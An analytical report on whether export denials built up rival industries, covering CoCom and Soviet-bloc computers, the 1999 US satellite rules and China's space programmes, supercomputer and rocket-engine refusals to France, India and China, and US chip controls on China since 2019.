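Comparing East Germany with the Soviet Union helps separate some of these causes, because CoCom restricted both. East Germany's ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and its circuit boards came close to Western quality. The CIA credited the country's manufacturing experience and its access to technology in West Germany. So a planned economy under embargo could do noticeably better than the Soviet Union did. But East Germany's advantage came partly from closer contact with the West, which suggests that isolation did harm, whether it came from CoCom or from Moscow's travel rules.

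Western European computer makers had free access to American technology, yet most still struggled against American firms in their home markets, even with some government protection. So lifting the embargo would not necessarily have improved the Soviet computer industry, though it would have given Soviet users better computers.

On this evidence, the embargo was a secondary cause of both the gap and the industry. Before CoCom controlled computers, the Soviet Union already wanted an independent supply of a strategic technology, and its planners wanted a compatible family of computers because their existing machines could not work together. CoCom gave them another reason to build computers at home and slowed the work. It probably also made them rely more on manuals and less on licences and training.

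### What happened when Western computers became available

When CoCom stopped restricting sales of ordinary office computers in 1990, Comecon, the bloc's economic organisation, was already falling apart. Its members' computer makers could not compete with foreign manufacturers, and the hardware sector virtually disappeared, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Tens of thousands of computer specialists left for jobs in Western Europe. French cotton spinning, by contrast, survived the return of foreign competition after Napoleon's blockade.

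The makers also lost their guaranteed customers just as foreign competition arrived. Cappiello notes that Bulgaria had built twelve computer plants in the 1970s and sold their output almost exclusively to the Soviet Union, so the plants would have been in trouble even if nobody in Eastern Europe had bought a Western computer. The market was also moving away from large shared machines. Levin dates the end of the classic ES era to between 1985 and 1987, when personal computers arrived. An industry with a stable home economy might have lasted longer, but it would still have had to sell old designs to customers who could now buy new ones.

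### How independent did the bloc become?

People who worry that denial "hardens" a rival mean that it leaves the rival less vulnerable to the next refusal. In production, the Soviet bloc did become less vulnerable. By 1979 only the United States and its companies' foreign plants made more computer hardware than the Soviet Union, according to Goodman, and Washington could no longer deprive ordinary Soviet offices of computers by refusing a licence. After 1973 the state also began building four more computer plants, according to the second part of Przhijalkovskiy's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*.

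The bloc was much less independent in design. Its engineers waited to see what IBM did before deciding on their next step, and by 1980 they were working on copies of the System/370, the System/360's successor. The more programs Soviet users had for IBM-compatible computers, the harder it would have been to change direction. IBM was also moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microprograms, and the CIA expected the bloc to turn to spying on the company to keep its own computers compatible with IBM's.

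This kind of self-reliance depended on continued access to American software and manuals. Goodman saw no effective way for the United States to withhold those for the System/360, because IBM had thousands of customers around the world who needed them. He thought a serious attempt would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union.

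## Did the US satellite restrictions of 1999 build up China's space industry?

In March 1999 the United States put commercial communications satellites back under the rules it uses for weapons exports. In practice this ended sales of American satellites to China and launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets. European firms began to advertise satellites without American parts, and China went on to build its own navigation system and space station. The episode is therefore often cited as an example of export controls that backfire, although Europe and China also had other reasons to build up their space industries, and some of the Chinese programmes are older than the restrictions.

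### American satellites on Chinese rockets

In 1988 President Reagan agreed to let China launch American-built satellites, and the first went up in April 1990. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress banned such launches unless the president granted a waiver, but presidents kept granting waivers. By 1999 China had attempted 28 launches of Western satellites, most of them American, according to Erickson's *China's space development history* (2014).

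Three of the rockets exploded while carrying American-built satellites. The first two, in December 1992 and January 1995, carried satellites made by Hughes, and the third, in February 1996, carried one made by Loral. That rocket tilted as it left the tower, flew into a village near Xichang and killed or injured more than a hundred people, as Lamb recounts in *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (2005).

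Insurers would not cover more launches until someone outside China confirmed that the Chinese had fixed the problem, so American engineers discussed the causes with Chinese engineers. Hughes recommended changes to the fairing, the nose cone that protects the satellite. After the 1996 crash, Loral chaired a review committee that interviewed over 100 Chinese engineers and technicians. The committee gave China its report before consulting the State Department's licensing officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a 2003 chronology of the affair.

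In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up an inquiry, known as the Cox Committee after its Republican chairman. The committee worried less about stolen hardware than about China learning American methods of diagnosing failures, because China's satellite rockets and long-range missiles share much of their technology. It concluded that Loral and Hughes had both broken the law, but it expected any benefit to Chinese missiles to be in reliability, not range or accuracy. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the case, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, paid $32 million.

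China's official reply, *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* (1999), says that Chinese engineers themselves found the 1996 fault, a bad electrical connection in the guidance system. The Cox Committee believed that the Chinese had stopped looking in the right place until Loral's reviewers redirected them. The reply dates the decision to run the crucial simulation to 9 April, about two weeks before the reviewers first met. Loral also maintained that the Chinese had found the fault, though both Loral and China had an interest in playing down the help. Erickson thinks the Americans probably did help, because China had 28 successful launches in a row between 1997 and 2003. But the Chinese had also spent five months testing the failed system, which could explain the improvement too.

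Congress changed the law in October 1998, before the committee had finished its report. Lamb attributes this largely to politics. Republicans were fighting President Clinton over several scandals, opponents of closer ties with China wanted tighter controls, and the State Department wanted to win back its authority over satellites from the Commerce Department.

### What the munitions rules covered

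The State Department licenses weapons exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods, which had included all commercial communications satellites since 1996. Commerce reviewed satellite exports with a presumption of approval, as Burris explains in *Tilting at windmills* (2010). The new law returned satellite licensing to the State Department from 15 March 1999 and took away the president's power to reclassify satellites. Satellites became the only dual-use goods that American law required officials to treat as weapons, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012).

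The rules covered any part that a manufacturer had modified in any way for a satellite, and they still applied after the part left the United States. If a French company built a satellite with one such American part, it needed US permission to deliver the satellite to a Chinese customer or launch it on a Chinese rocket. No other country with a space industry had rules like these. Lamb quotes an analyst who found that the State Department also claimed control over basic research and over dealings with foreign operators who had been flying American-built satellites for years.

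Buyers in friendly countries faced delays too. An American manufacturer needed approval before it could discuss technical details with a customer, or with insurers, most of whom were in London. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a January 2006 essay in The Space Review, attributes several lost orders to this approval process. Intelsat and Telesat Canada each gave a contract to the European company Astrium, and in 2003 the Arab operator Arabsat chose Astrium over Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, for two satellites.

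### Did American satellite makers lose their market?

The most widely quoted figures come from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). The American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 41 per cent in 2002–2005, and the *Assessment* attributes the decline partly to ITAR. Companies estimated that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, which was about 17 per cent of the industry's foreign sales but only 1 per cent of its total revenue.

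The Space Review reports a steeper fall, from an average of 83 per cent before the change to 50 per cent afterwards. Its figures cover only commercial communications satellites, while the Air Force figures cover satellite manufacturing more broadly. The two sources also compare different years.

European companies saw a business opportunity in the restrictions. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite, one with no parts that needed an American licence. It appealed to customers mainly because they could launch it on a cheap Chinese rocket or sell it to China.

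*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), written for CSIS, argues that ITAR-free satellites had little to do with the American decline. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. The high American share of 1996 to 1998 therefore came mostly from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR still applied to most of them. The first ITAR-free satellite was launched in April 2005, so such satellites could have affected only the last year of the low period.

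Hoffner also points out that the telecommunications bust of the early 2000s hit American companies hard, and that the figures in the studies blaming ITAR ended too early. The American share was back near its old level by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, with the rules still in force. He accepts that the share might have been higher without the rules. Lamb adds that exchange rates hurt American exporters and that European governments supported their own manufacturers.

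The State Department found that the best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite, by then made by Alcatel's successor Thales Alenia Space, contained components whose American suppliers had never obtained the necessary licences. By 2013 Thales had abandoned the product. Even a large, experienced European manufacturer with a commercial reason to avoid American components had failed to do so.

The loss of Chinese customers is much easier to establish. According to the Space Review, Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to American rules between 1999 and early 2006, and placed at least six orders with European and Israeli suppliers. Losses outside China were probably real but modest. In a survey for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), 257 American organisations, between a fifth and a quarter of those that answered, reported that the rules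 had led foreign customers to avoid American parts or design them out. Companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to report losses.

### What China could build before 1999

China launched its first satellite in 1970. In 1975 it became the third country to bring one back from orbit, and in 1984 it put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit. Erickson writes that China gave satellites priority partly because it could not buy them abroad after its split with the Soviet Union around 1960. Before the split, Moscow had supplied missiles and blueprints but had never helped with satellites. If a foreign refusal to supply technology pushed China into building satellites, it was probably the Soviet Union's.

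Communications satellites were still a weak point for China in the 1990s. The DFH-3, the most advanced Chinese model, first reached its proper orbit in 1997, with an antenna and other important parts from European companies. In early 1999 it was the only Chinese-built communications satellite still working, and China leased or bought most of its satellite capacity from abroad. In 1997 China had ordered the Chinasat-8 satellite from Loral for $200 million. According to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*, Washington blocked the export, and the satellite was still in the United States years later.

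The restrictions also damaged an industry in which China was already competitive. Denial normally gives local producers more customers, but these rules took customers away from China's rocket makers, because most commercial satellites were American or had American parts. Erickson blames the rules for a slump of about ten years in which Chinese rockets flew very few commercial missions, and none at all between 2000 and 2003. ITAR was not the only obstacle, because from September 2001 the United States also banned satellite exports to China as punishment for spreading missile technology.

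### What China built and sold afterwards

China's next communications satellite, the DFH-4, was a big improvement on the DFH-3, with a design life of 15 years instead of eight. It had won four commercial contracts by 2006, according to *Development of DFH-4, the third generation of China GEO platform* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2006). Nigeria and Venezuela were the first foreign buyers, followed by Pakistan, Bolivia, Belarus and Algeria.

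China sold these satellites and their launches as a package. CGWIC's *Satellite In-Orbit Delivery*, a sales page from China's state launch company, offers a DFH-4 delivered in orbit, so the customer does not have to arrange a launch. Chinese state banks lent several of the buyers most of the money. The Space Review attributes the sales to Nigeria and Venezuela to fear of American export policy, but a country with little money and no space industry might have wanted such a package anyway. The American rules did give China a reason to offer it, because its rockets could no longer carry most foreign satellites and selling its own satellites abroad was one way to keep the rockets in commercial use.

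The early results were poor. The first DFH-4, launched in 2006, never opened its solar panels, and Nigeria's DFH-4 lost power in 2008, about 18 months after launch. China replaced the Nigerian satellite in 2011. *DFH-4 Series*, from the manufacturer, the China Academy of Space Technology (CAST), now lists more than 30 successful deliveries. CAST has also tested a larger model, the DFH-5, in orbit.

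Erickson found that nearly every recent Chinese satellite had benefited significantly from foreign technology or know-how, including help from Russia, Brazil, the European Space Agency and a British company, Surrey Satellite Technology. He thought China's progress would have been limited without it. With CoCom gone, Washington could not veto European sales. The case therefore shows how a country responds when it loses one supplier but can still turn to others, which is an easier position than the Soviet bloc's.

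### Had China already decided?

China's main space programmes began before the restrictions or were well advanced when they took effect:

| Programme | Beginnings | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed spaceflight | Programme began in January 1992 | First astronaut in 2003, space station completed in 2022 |
| DFH-4 communications satellite | Research from 1996, government approval in 2001 | First launch in 2006, more than 30 delivered |
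| BeiDou navigation system | Plans announced by 1999, first test satellite in 2000 | Regional service in 2012, global service in 2020 |

The restrictions are more likely to have influenced the DFH-4 than any other programme, because it replaced a product China could no longer buy from the United States. But its engineers started work in 1996, the year Washington made American satellites easier to export. The head of CAST had also hoped to sell world-standard satellites by 2000, an ambition he must have formed well before the law took effect, since a satellite takes years to develop. However, the government approved the full programme only in 2001, two years after the law, and by then the blocked export of Chinasat-8 would have been a good argument for funding it.

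Chinese officials gave other reasons in public. In September 2001 a manager at the main state space company announced plans for 35 satellites in five years, mainly for economic development, according to CERNET's *China to Launch 35 Satellites in Five Years* (2001). An official quoted by PLA Daily (2004) said China's 16 working satellites were far too few for its growing economy and its defence. Li and colleagues write that the DFH-4 was meant to meet demand at home and abroad and to make Chinese satellites more reliable. Demand alone would have justified a large programme, though these statements don't rule out a private wish to be free of American suppliers.

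BeiDou was partly an attempt at self-reliance. China's armed forces had been using American GPS and its Russian equivalent, and the United States and Russia could have degraded or withheld the signals in a war. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger describe this reasoning, in which a government pays for a domestic alternative because it expects to be denied the foreign one. But the 1999 law concerned satellites and their parts, not GPS signals, and China would have had the same worry without it.

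China's space station has a similar history. Since 2011 a US law has barred NASA from most joint projects with China, and China has never taken part in the International Space Station. But China's crewed space programme was already nearly 20 years old when Congress passed the law.

### Looser rules for everyone except China

In 2012 the Defense and State Departments advised Congress to let the president return ordinary communications satellites to Commerce Department control. They warned that strict controls "will not stop development of foreign, and possibly adversarial, space assets". They also thought the controls deprived the United States of information, because Washington learned less about what foreign buyers were building when they avoided American parts. The administration was already campaigning for looser export rules, but the Pentagon would have been unlikely to support the change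 if it had thought the controls were holding rivals back.

In a law of January 2013, Congress agreed to let the Commerce Department license satellite exports, but it insisted on keeping the embargo on China. After the change took effect in November 2014, a satellite with any American content still could not go to China or fly on a Chinese rocket. Hoffner suggests that this exclusion made the reform politically possible. In October 2024 the Commerce Department eased the rules again for allies, starting with Australia, Canada and Britain, and again left out China.

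### Did the gap narrow, and would the industry survive competition?

China has clearly caught up with the United States in the range of things it can do in space. In 2014 Erickson judged that it had only a fraction of America's overall space capability and significant gaps in every use of satellites. Since then it has completed a global navigation system and a permanently crewed station. Its launches rose from 18 in 2012, by Erickson's count, to about 90 in 2025. But the United States, which launched less often than China in 2012, launched roughly twice as often in 2025, mostly because of SpaceX's reusable rockets. So the gap in capabilities narrowed while a gap in launches opened. If the restrictions had caused either change, one would expect it to have begun soon after 1999, but neither did.

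China still cannot buy American satellites, so it is impossible to know whether its satellite makers would survive renewed American competition. Those makers did face European competition while ITAR-free satellites were on sale. The first, Apstar-6, went to a Hong Kong operator with Chinese state owners. When Thales withdrew the product, Chinese operators lost their main Western alternative, and the later Apstar-6D uses China's DFH-4 design. The restrictions therefore probably protected China's satellite makers more after about 2013 than just after 1999, and by 2013 the DFH-4 was already in production.

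## What happened when France, India and China were refused supercomputers and rocket engines?

CoCom's embargo covered so many goods for so long that its effects are harder to isolate than those of refusing one kind of machine to one buyer. In the 1960s the United States refused to sell France a supercomputer, one of the fastest computers of its day. It later refused to sell India a supercomputer and China the processors for one, and it persuaded Russia not to teach India how to make an advanced rocket engine. Each time, the United States said it was worried about nuclear weapons or missiles. All three countries then built their own technology, but it did not always replace what they had been refused.

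### France's Plan Calcul

In the early 1960s President Charles de Gaulle was building a French nuclear force outside NATO's control. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (20 April 1964) told officials to withhold equipment that would help France make warheads or missiles by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs". The French atomic energy agency, the CEA, wanted a Control Data 6600 supercomputer, the model Washington later refused to the Soviet institute at Serpukhov.

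American officials were unsure whether to block computer sales to France. Late in 1964, Rusk wrote in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that the decision on two pending sales depended mainly on whether blocking them would hold back the French weapons programme enough to justify interfering with trade. *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) dates the licence refusal to May 1965, though other accounts give May 1966.

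In July 1966 the French government launched Plan Calcul, a programme to build up a national computer industry. Archive references in *Plan Calcul* (2022) show that officials were already writing reports on the industry in 1965, although people often describe the programme as a response to the refusal. The officials had another reason to worry, because the American company General Electric had taken a large stake in Bull, France's main computer maker, in 1964.

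The plan also aimed at a different product: medium-sized computers, mostly for administration. It created a company called CII to make them, which started by selling an American design under licence. According to Mounier-Kuhn, CII's Iris 80 was comparable to a model in IBM's System/360 family, and the plan for a very large computer stayed vague.

French scientists soon had less need for a French supercomputer. In October 1966, France and the United States agreed that the CEA's civil side could buy American machines, while the ban on its weapons division continued. The civil side received a Control Data 6600 a year later and one of IBM's largest computers in 1968. Amouyal (1990), in *The Beginnings of Computing Activities at the Atomic Energy Authority, 1952-1972*, writes that the CEA bought such machines for both civilian and military research, so weapons researchers may have used them despite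 the ban.

France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, while the ban on the weapons division was still in force. The division's official history, CEA/DAM (2025), credits physics and laboratory work with solving the last problem. It also gives reasons for the delay unrelated to computers. The armed forces at first preferred a simpler weapon, and de Gaulle did not officially make the hydrogen bomb a priority until January 1966.

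The ban lasted at least another seven years. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt noted in the 1975 *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that Washington had consistently told IBM it could not sell advanced computers for French weapons design. The next year, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended an exception for a Control Data 7600. Kissinger thought another refusal might slow the French programme "somewhat" but would not stop it.

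CII never became a strong competitor, and in 1976 it merged with Bull, by then partly owned by another American company, Honeywell. *Plan Calcul* concludes that the state ended up as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer, which it had set out to avoid. When the weapons division needed a new supercomputer in 2001, it bought one from the American company HP. According to the CEA's *Computing centres machines*, the division first chose Bull for its main supercomputer in 2005, 40 years after the refusal. That machine still used Intel processors.

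### India's PARAM computers

India wanted a Cray X-MP, an American supercomputer, to forecast the monsoon. In November 1987 the Indian government told parliament that the United States would release the X-MP/14 but not the larger X-MP/24 (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). The government added that both used identical processors and that the smaller one met India's needs. The weather centre got its Cray, under American supervision.

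India also decided in 1987 to build its own supercomputer. In *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, Patnaik attributes the decision to delays in getting the Cray and a belief that Indian engineers could build one. The government set up an organisation, C-DAC, in August 1988 with about $12 million for three years. Other Indian laboratories worked on similar machines around the same time.

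C-DAC's computer, PARAM, linked up to 256 cheap processors that each worked on part of a problem. The processors were transputers, chips that the British company Inmos designed for such networks. This approach avoided the hardest part of copying a Cray, which was building the few very fast, specialized processors that gave it its speed. C-DAC showed a 64-processor prototype in Zurich in 1990 and delivered the full machine in August 1991, on time and within budget.

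PARAM could in theory do a billion calculations a second (one gigaflops):

256 processors × 4.25 million = 1,088 million

On real programs, PARAM ran at 100 to 200 million floating-point operations per second, because its processors spent much of their time waiting for one another or for data. A single X-MP processor had a theoretical maximum of a little over 200 million. PARAM was therefore useful, but roughly in the class of the smaller Cray that India could already buy. Cray's best machine of 1991 had a theoretical maximum of 16 billion.

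A second Cray sale, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, collapsed in December 1992 after a two-year argument in Washington over safeguards. Auerbach's 1993 Washington Post article, reprinted as *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), reports that the finished $10 million computer was still in Cray's factory and that nobody else wanted it. Auerbach also says the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than that Cray. That figure probably refers to theoretical speed, since it is far higher than anything Patnaik reports from real programs.

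Both sides in Washington said the outcome proved them right. A Cray manager complained that the government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, replied that India's having to build its own computer vindicated the policy. He had a point if the purpose was to make India spend time and money, but India could now use PARAM in its nuclear programme without American inspectors.

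American supercomputers were back on sale in India by 1996. According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs in five years, but the weather centre reportedly planned to buy a new Cray. So did the country's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own parallel computer. Its head of computing said the centre would have to modify its own machines for some high-speed jobs. An engineer who had moved the weather programs to PARAM said the results were inexact and the performance unstable. C-DAC's director disputed his account, and the engineer had since joined Cray's parent company. C-DAC still builds PARAM computers, some with Nvidia chips.

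### India's cryogenic rocket engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines, which helps a rocket carry heavy communications satellites to high orbits. But liquid hydrogen must be kept at around −253°C, and pumping it at high speed into a very hot engine is difficult.

In January 1991 India's space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy cryogenic engines from the Soviet export agency Glavkosmos, along with the know-how to make them. Until then, ISRO had done only small-scale work on such engines. In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both organisations, saying the deal broke international guidelines on missile exports. Critics pointed out that cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles, because crews cannot keep such missiles fuelled and ready to launch.

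Russia gave way in July 1993, partly because it wanted to launch Western satellites and work with NASA. It dropped the transfer of know-how but still sold India seven finished rocket stages. In 1994 India approved a project to develop its own stage. It flew its new rocket with a Russian stage in 2001. The first Indian stage failed in April 2010 when a fuel pump stopped, and the second worked in January 2014, about 20 years after the refusal.

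The Indian engine performed about as well as the Russian one ISRO had based it on. The United States first flew a hydrogen-fuelled stage successfully in 1963, so in one sense India was 50 years behind. But ISRO stopped using Russian stages and developed a larger cryogenic engine for the rocket that launched its Moon lander in 2023.

### China's Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer built with Intel processors, led the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest computers from June 2013. It ran the ranking's standard test at 33.9 petaflops, or 33.9 million billion calculations a second. Its builders planned to roughly double its theoretical speed with newer Intel chips, but the US government refused Intel a licence. On 18 February 2015 the Commerce Department added the university that had built Tianhe-2 and three supercomputing centres to its Entity List of foreign organisations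 that need a licence to receive American goods. The department said in its notice that China was believed to use the Tianhe computers for work on nuclear explosives.

Sixteen months later a different Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place at 93 petaflops, using 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. It was more than five times as fast as the best American machine in the ranking. Sixteen months is too short to design such a processor and build a supercomputer around it, and an earlier Sunway computer had been running on Chinese processors since 2011. Many commentators nevertheless concluded that the refusal had backfired.

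The direct response to the refusal took longer. Tianhe-2's builders replaced its Intel accelerators, the chips that did most of the calculating, with a Chinese design. The upgraded computer appeared in the ranking in June 2018 at 61 petaflops, still using its original Intel main processors.

TaihuLight was also less impressive on some kinds of work. The ranking's test mainly measures arithmetic speed, while many scientific programs depend more on moving data in and out of memory. On a 2016 test of memory-heavy work, TaihuLight reached about 0.37 petaflops and the older Tianhe-2 about 0.58.

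The United States has not lifted the restrictions, so nobody knows whether Chinese laboratories would return to American processors. In the years after the refusal, most other Chinese computers in the ranking still used Intel chips.

### What made a substitute work

| Case | Refusal | Already under way | Working substitute | Compared with the leader | When imports were available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
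| France, supercomputers | May 1965 or May 1966 | Reports on the computer industry | None from Plan Calcul; Bull machine in 2005 | Plan Calcul made only medium-sized computers | Civil side bought American from 1967 |
| India, supercomputers | Larger Cray by November 1987; second sale failed in December 1992 | Little | August 1991, about 4 years | 1 gigaflops in theory, against 16 for Cray's best | Some major users wanted Crays again |
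| India, rocket engine | July 1993 | Small-scale research | January 2014, about 20 years | Close to the Russian engine | Flew Russian stages until 2010, then its own |
| China, supercomputers | February 2015 | Chinese processors in use since 2011 | TaihuLight in 16 months; Tianhe-2 upgrade in about 3 years | Fastest in the world on the standard test | Restrictions remain |

The substitutes did best when they had to do one job for the state. ISRO needed an engine to put its own satellites into orbit, and the cost of each engine mattered much less than it would to a commercial launch company. CII, by contrast, had to persuade ordinary offices to choose its computers over IBM's. India's weather centre was also a government customer, but it already had programs written for a Cray, so it had some of a commercial user's reasons to stay with its supplier.

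None of the successful projects had to make everything itself. C-DAC could buy British chips, and in 1992 it switched to a faster Intel chip. Patnaik writes that "only the chips were imported", but PARAM could not have been built without them. Washington had refused India a finished computer while the components were on general sale. India's rocket engineers could also fly and study Russian stages while they developed their own.

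The Sunway processor looks more independent, and the TOP500's organisers described it as designed and made in China, but its makers did not say which factory produced it or with what equipment. In 2015 Chinese chip designers could generally still use American design software and have their chips made in Taiwan, and Washington did not put Sunway's chip designers on the Entity List until April 2021. The case shows that China could design a good processor while the tools for making one were still available to buy.

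A small home market was enough for these projects. Thirty PARAMs in five years could sustain a research organisation, but so few would do little to lower the cost of making a chip, which falls as a factory gains experience. C-DAC avoided this problem by buying its chips from Inmos and Intel, which had many other customers. A country that also had to make the chips would need a much larger market.

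Patience helped most where the technology changed slowly. India could spend 20 years on a rocket engine because an engine of that type was still useful in 2014. The Cray meant for Bangalore was obsolete within three years, so a 20-year supercomputer project would have produced a machine that was long out of date.

### Why these cases are misleading as a sample

Historians and journalists remember these refusals because a national programme followed. They seldom write about refused buyers who gave up or made do with an older machine. CoCom turned down 31 requests in 1977 alone, and few people know what followed. Iraq and Libya also could not buy Crays in the early 1990s, and neither became known for building supercomputers.

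An invented example shows how much selective coverage can distort the apparent success rate. If governments refused 200 sales and 10 of the buyers built a working substitute, the true success rate would be 5 per cent. But if historians wrote about 9 of those 10 and only 6 of the other 190, then 9 of the 15 published cases, or 60 per cent, would be successes.

Some refusals would not appear in a list of rejected licence applications. In 1974, according to Kissinger, IBM asked US officials whether it should pursue French interest in a computer for weapons work, and they advised it not to.

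France, China and India had all exploded nuclear devices before these refusals. They already had capable scientists and governments willing to pay for difficult projects over many years, so their record is weak evidence of what a poorer or less determined country would do. It is more useful for comparing their programmes, since all three governments wanted a substitute. To estimate how often refusals lead to substitutes, researchers would have to start from a complete list of refusals or controlled goods, as some statistical studies try to do.

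## What have the chip controls cut off from China since 2019?

In 2015 Washington refused Intel processors to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, but the rest of the country could still buy them. Since 2019 the United States has cut off far more, first from the telecoms company Huawei and then from China as a whole. Chinese companies can no longer freely import the best AI accelerators, or the memory and machines they would need to make their own. In November 2026 Washington also restricted renting such chips in other countries. By then, however, it had loosened the rules on particular chips, and Beijing was blocking many of the chips Washington had allowed.

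### Huawei and SMIC

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, and Huawei lost access to many American components and to Google's apps for its new phones. It kept TSMC, its most important supplier, because TSMC made the chips in Taiwan and US rules generally did not cover a foreign product if controlled American content made up no more than a quarter of its value.

Washington closed this route in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule, which controls goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The May version covered chips Huawei had designed, and in August Washington widened it to any chip meant for Huawei. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei in mid-September. Samsung, the only other foundry at that level, came under the same rule. Washington still licensed sales of some less advanced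 chips to Huawei, such as Qualcomm's 4G phone processors, until May 2024.

Huawei's obvious alternative at home was SMIC, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in December 2020. This listing was much weaker than Huawei's, because officials would by default refuse licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Most chipmaking machines work for several generations of chips, so American suppliers could keep selling SMIC a lot of equipment. SMIC never received the EUV machine it had ordered from ASML, because the Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019.

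### Controls on a whole country

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department extended its controls from individual Chinese companies to the whole country. The new rule restricted sales of powerful accelerators, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, with similar limits for memory chips. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, and American equipment makers withdrew their engineers within days. The licence requirement restricted the transfer of know-how, which the Defense Science Board had judged in 1976 to be more important to control than finished products.

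The United States could not cut off China's access to chipmaking equipment alone, since Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September. A year later the Dutch added two older DUV models, which Washington had already restricted because of their American content.

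The Dutch and Japanese rules mainly list machines and do not name China. The American rules also depend on who the customer is and what the factory makes, and apply to foreign products and the work of American citizens. A machine below the Dutch limits could therefore go to an advanced Chinese factory unless the American rules covered it. Dutch and Japanese engineers could often keep servicing machines in factories that Americans had to leave.

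In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted 24 more types of equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with a limit low enough to cover every type then in production. The equipment rules applied to many foreign-made machines but exempted countries with similar controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea, whose companies make most of the world's HBM, got no exemption. The memory rule still allowed HBM into China if it was already mounted on a permitted accelerator.

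### How a performance threshold works

CoCom set its limits for computers by their processing data rate. The equivalent for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do twice as many operations if the numbers are half as long, so the multiplication puts different chips on roughly the same scale. Nvidia's A100 does 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

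624 × 8 = 4,992

The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the A100's connections to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it in China as the A800. It turned the H100 into the H800 in the same way. Both new chips could calculate as fast as the originals, and the slower connections mattered mostly when many chips trained one model together.

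In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, which put both chips off limits. It also added a test of performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Otherwise a manufacturer could have split a powerful processor into several small ones, each below the limit. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

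148 × 16 = 2,368

One limit for less powerful chips began at a TPP of 2,400 and another at a density of 3.2. The H20's area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, and the chip fell just below both limits.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection to other chips (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted from October 2022 |
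| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Restricted from October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Restricted from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Restricted from April 2025, reversed in July |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

The H20 had only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory was faster. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to reread much of the model for each fragment of a word, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic. The H20 could therefore sometimes beat the banned H100 at this work. When US officials restricted the H20 in April 2025, they set a memory speed limit of 1,400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then offered China the RTX Pro 6000D, which has a memory speed of 1,398 gigabytes a second.

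Nvidia could keep doing this because the rules set exact numerical limits that chip designers can stay under, and slowing down part of an existing design is much quicker than amending a regulation. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limits, she would control it the next day, but the H20 stayed legal for another 16 months.

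### The H20 and H200 decisions

The April 2025 restriction left Nvidia with H20s it could not sell, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the Trump administration said it would license the chips after all, a decision that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

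By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. At the end of July, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including a possible "backdoor", which Nvidia denied. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D.

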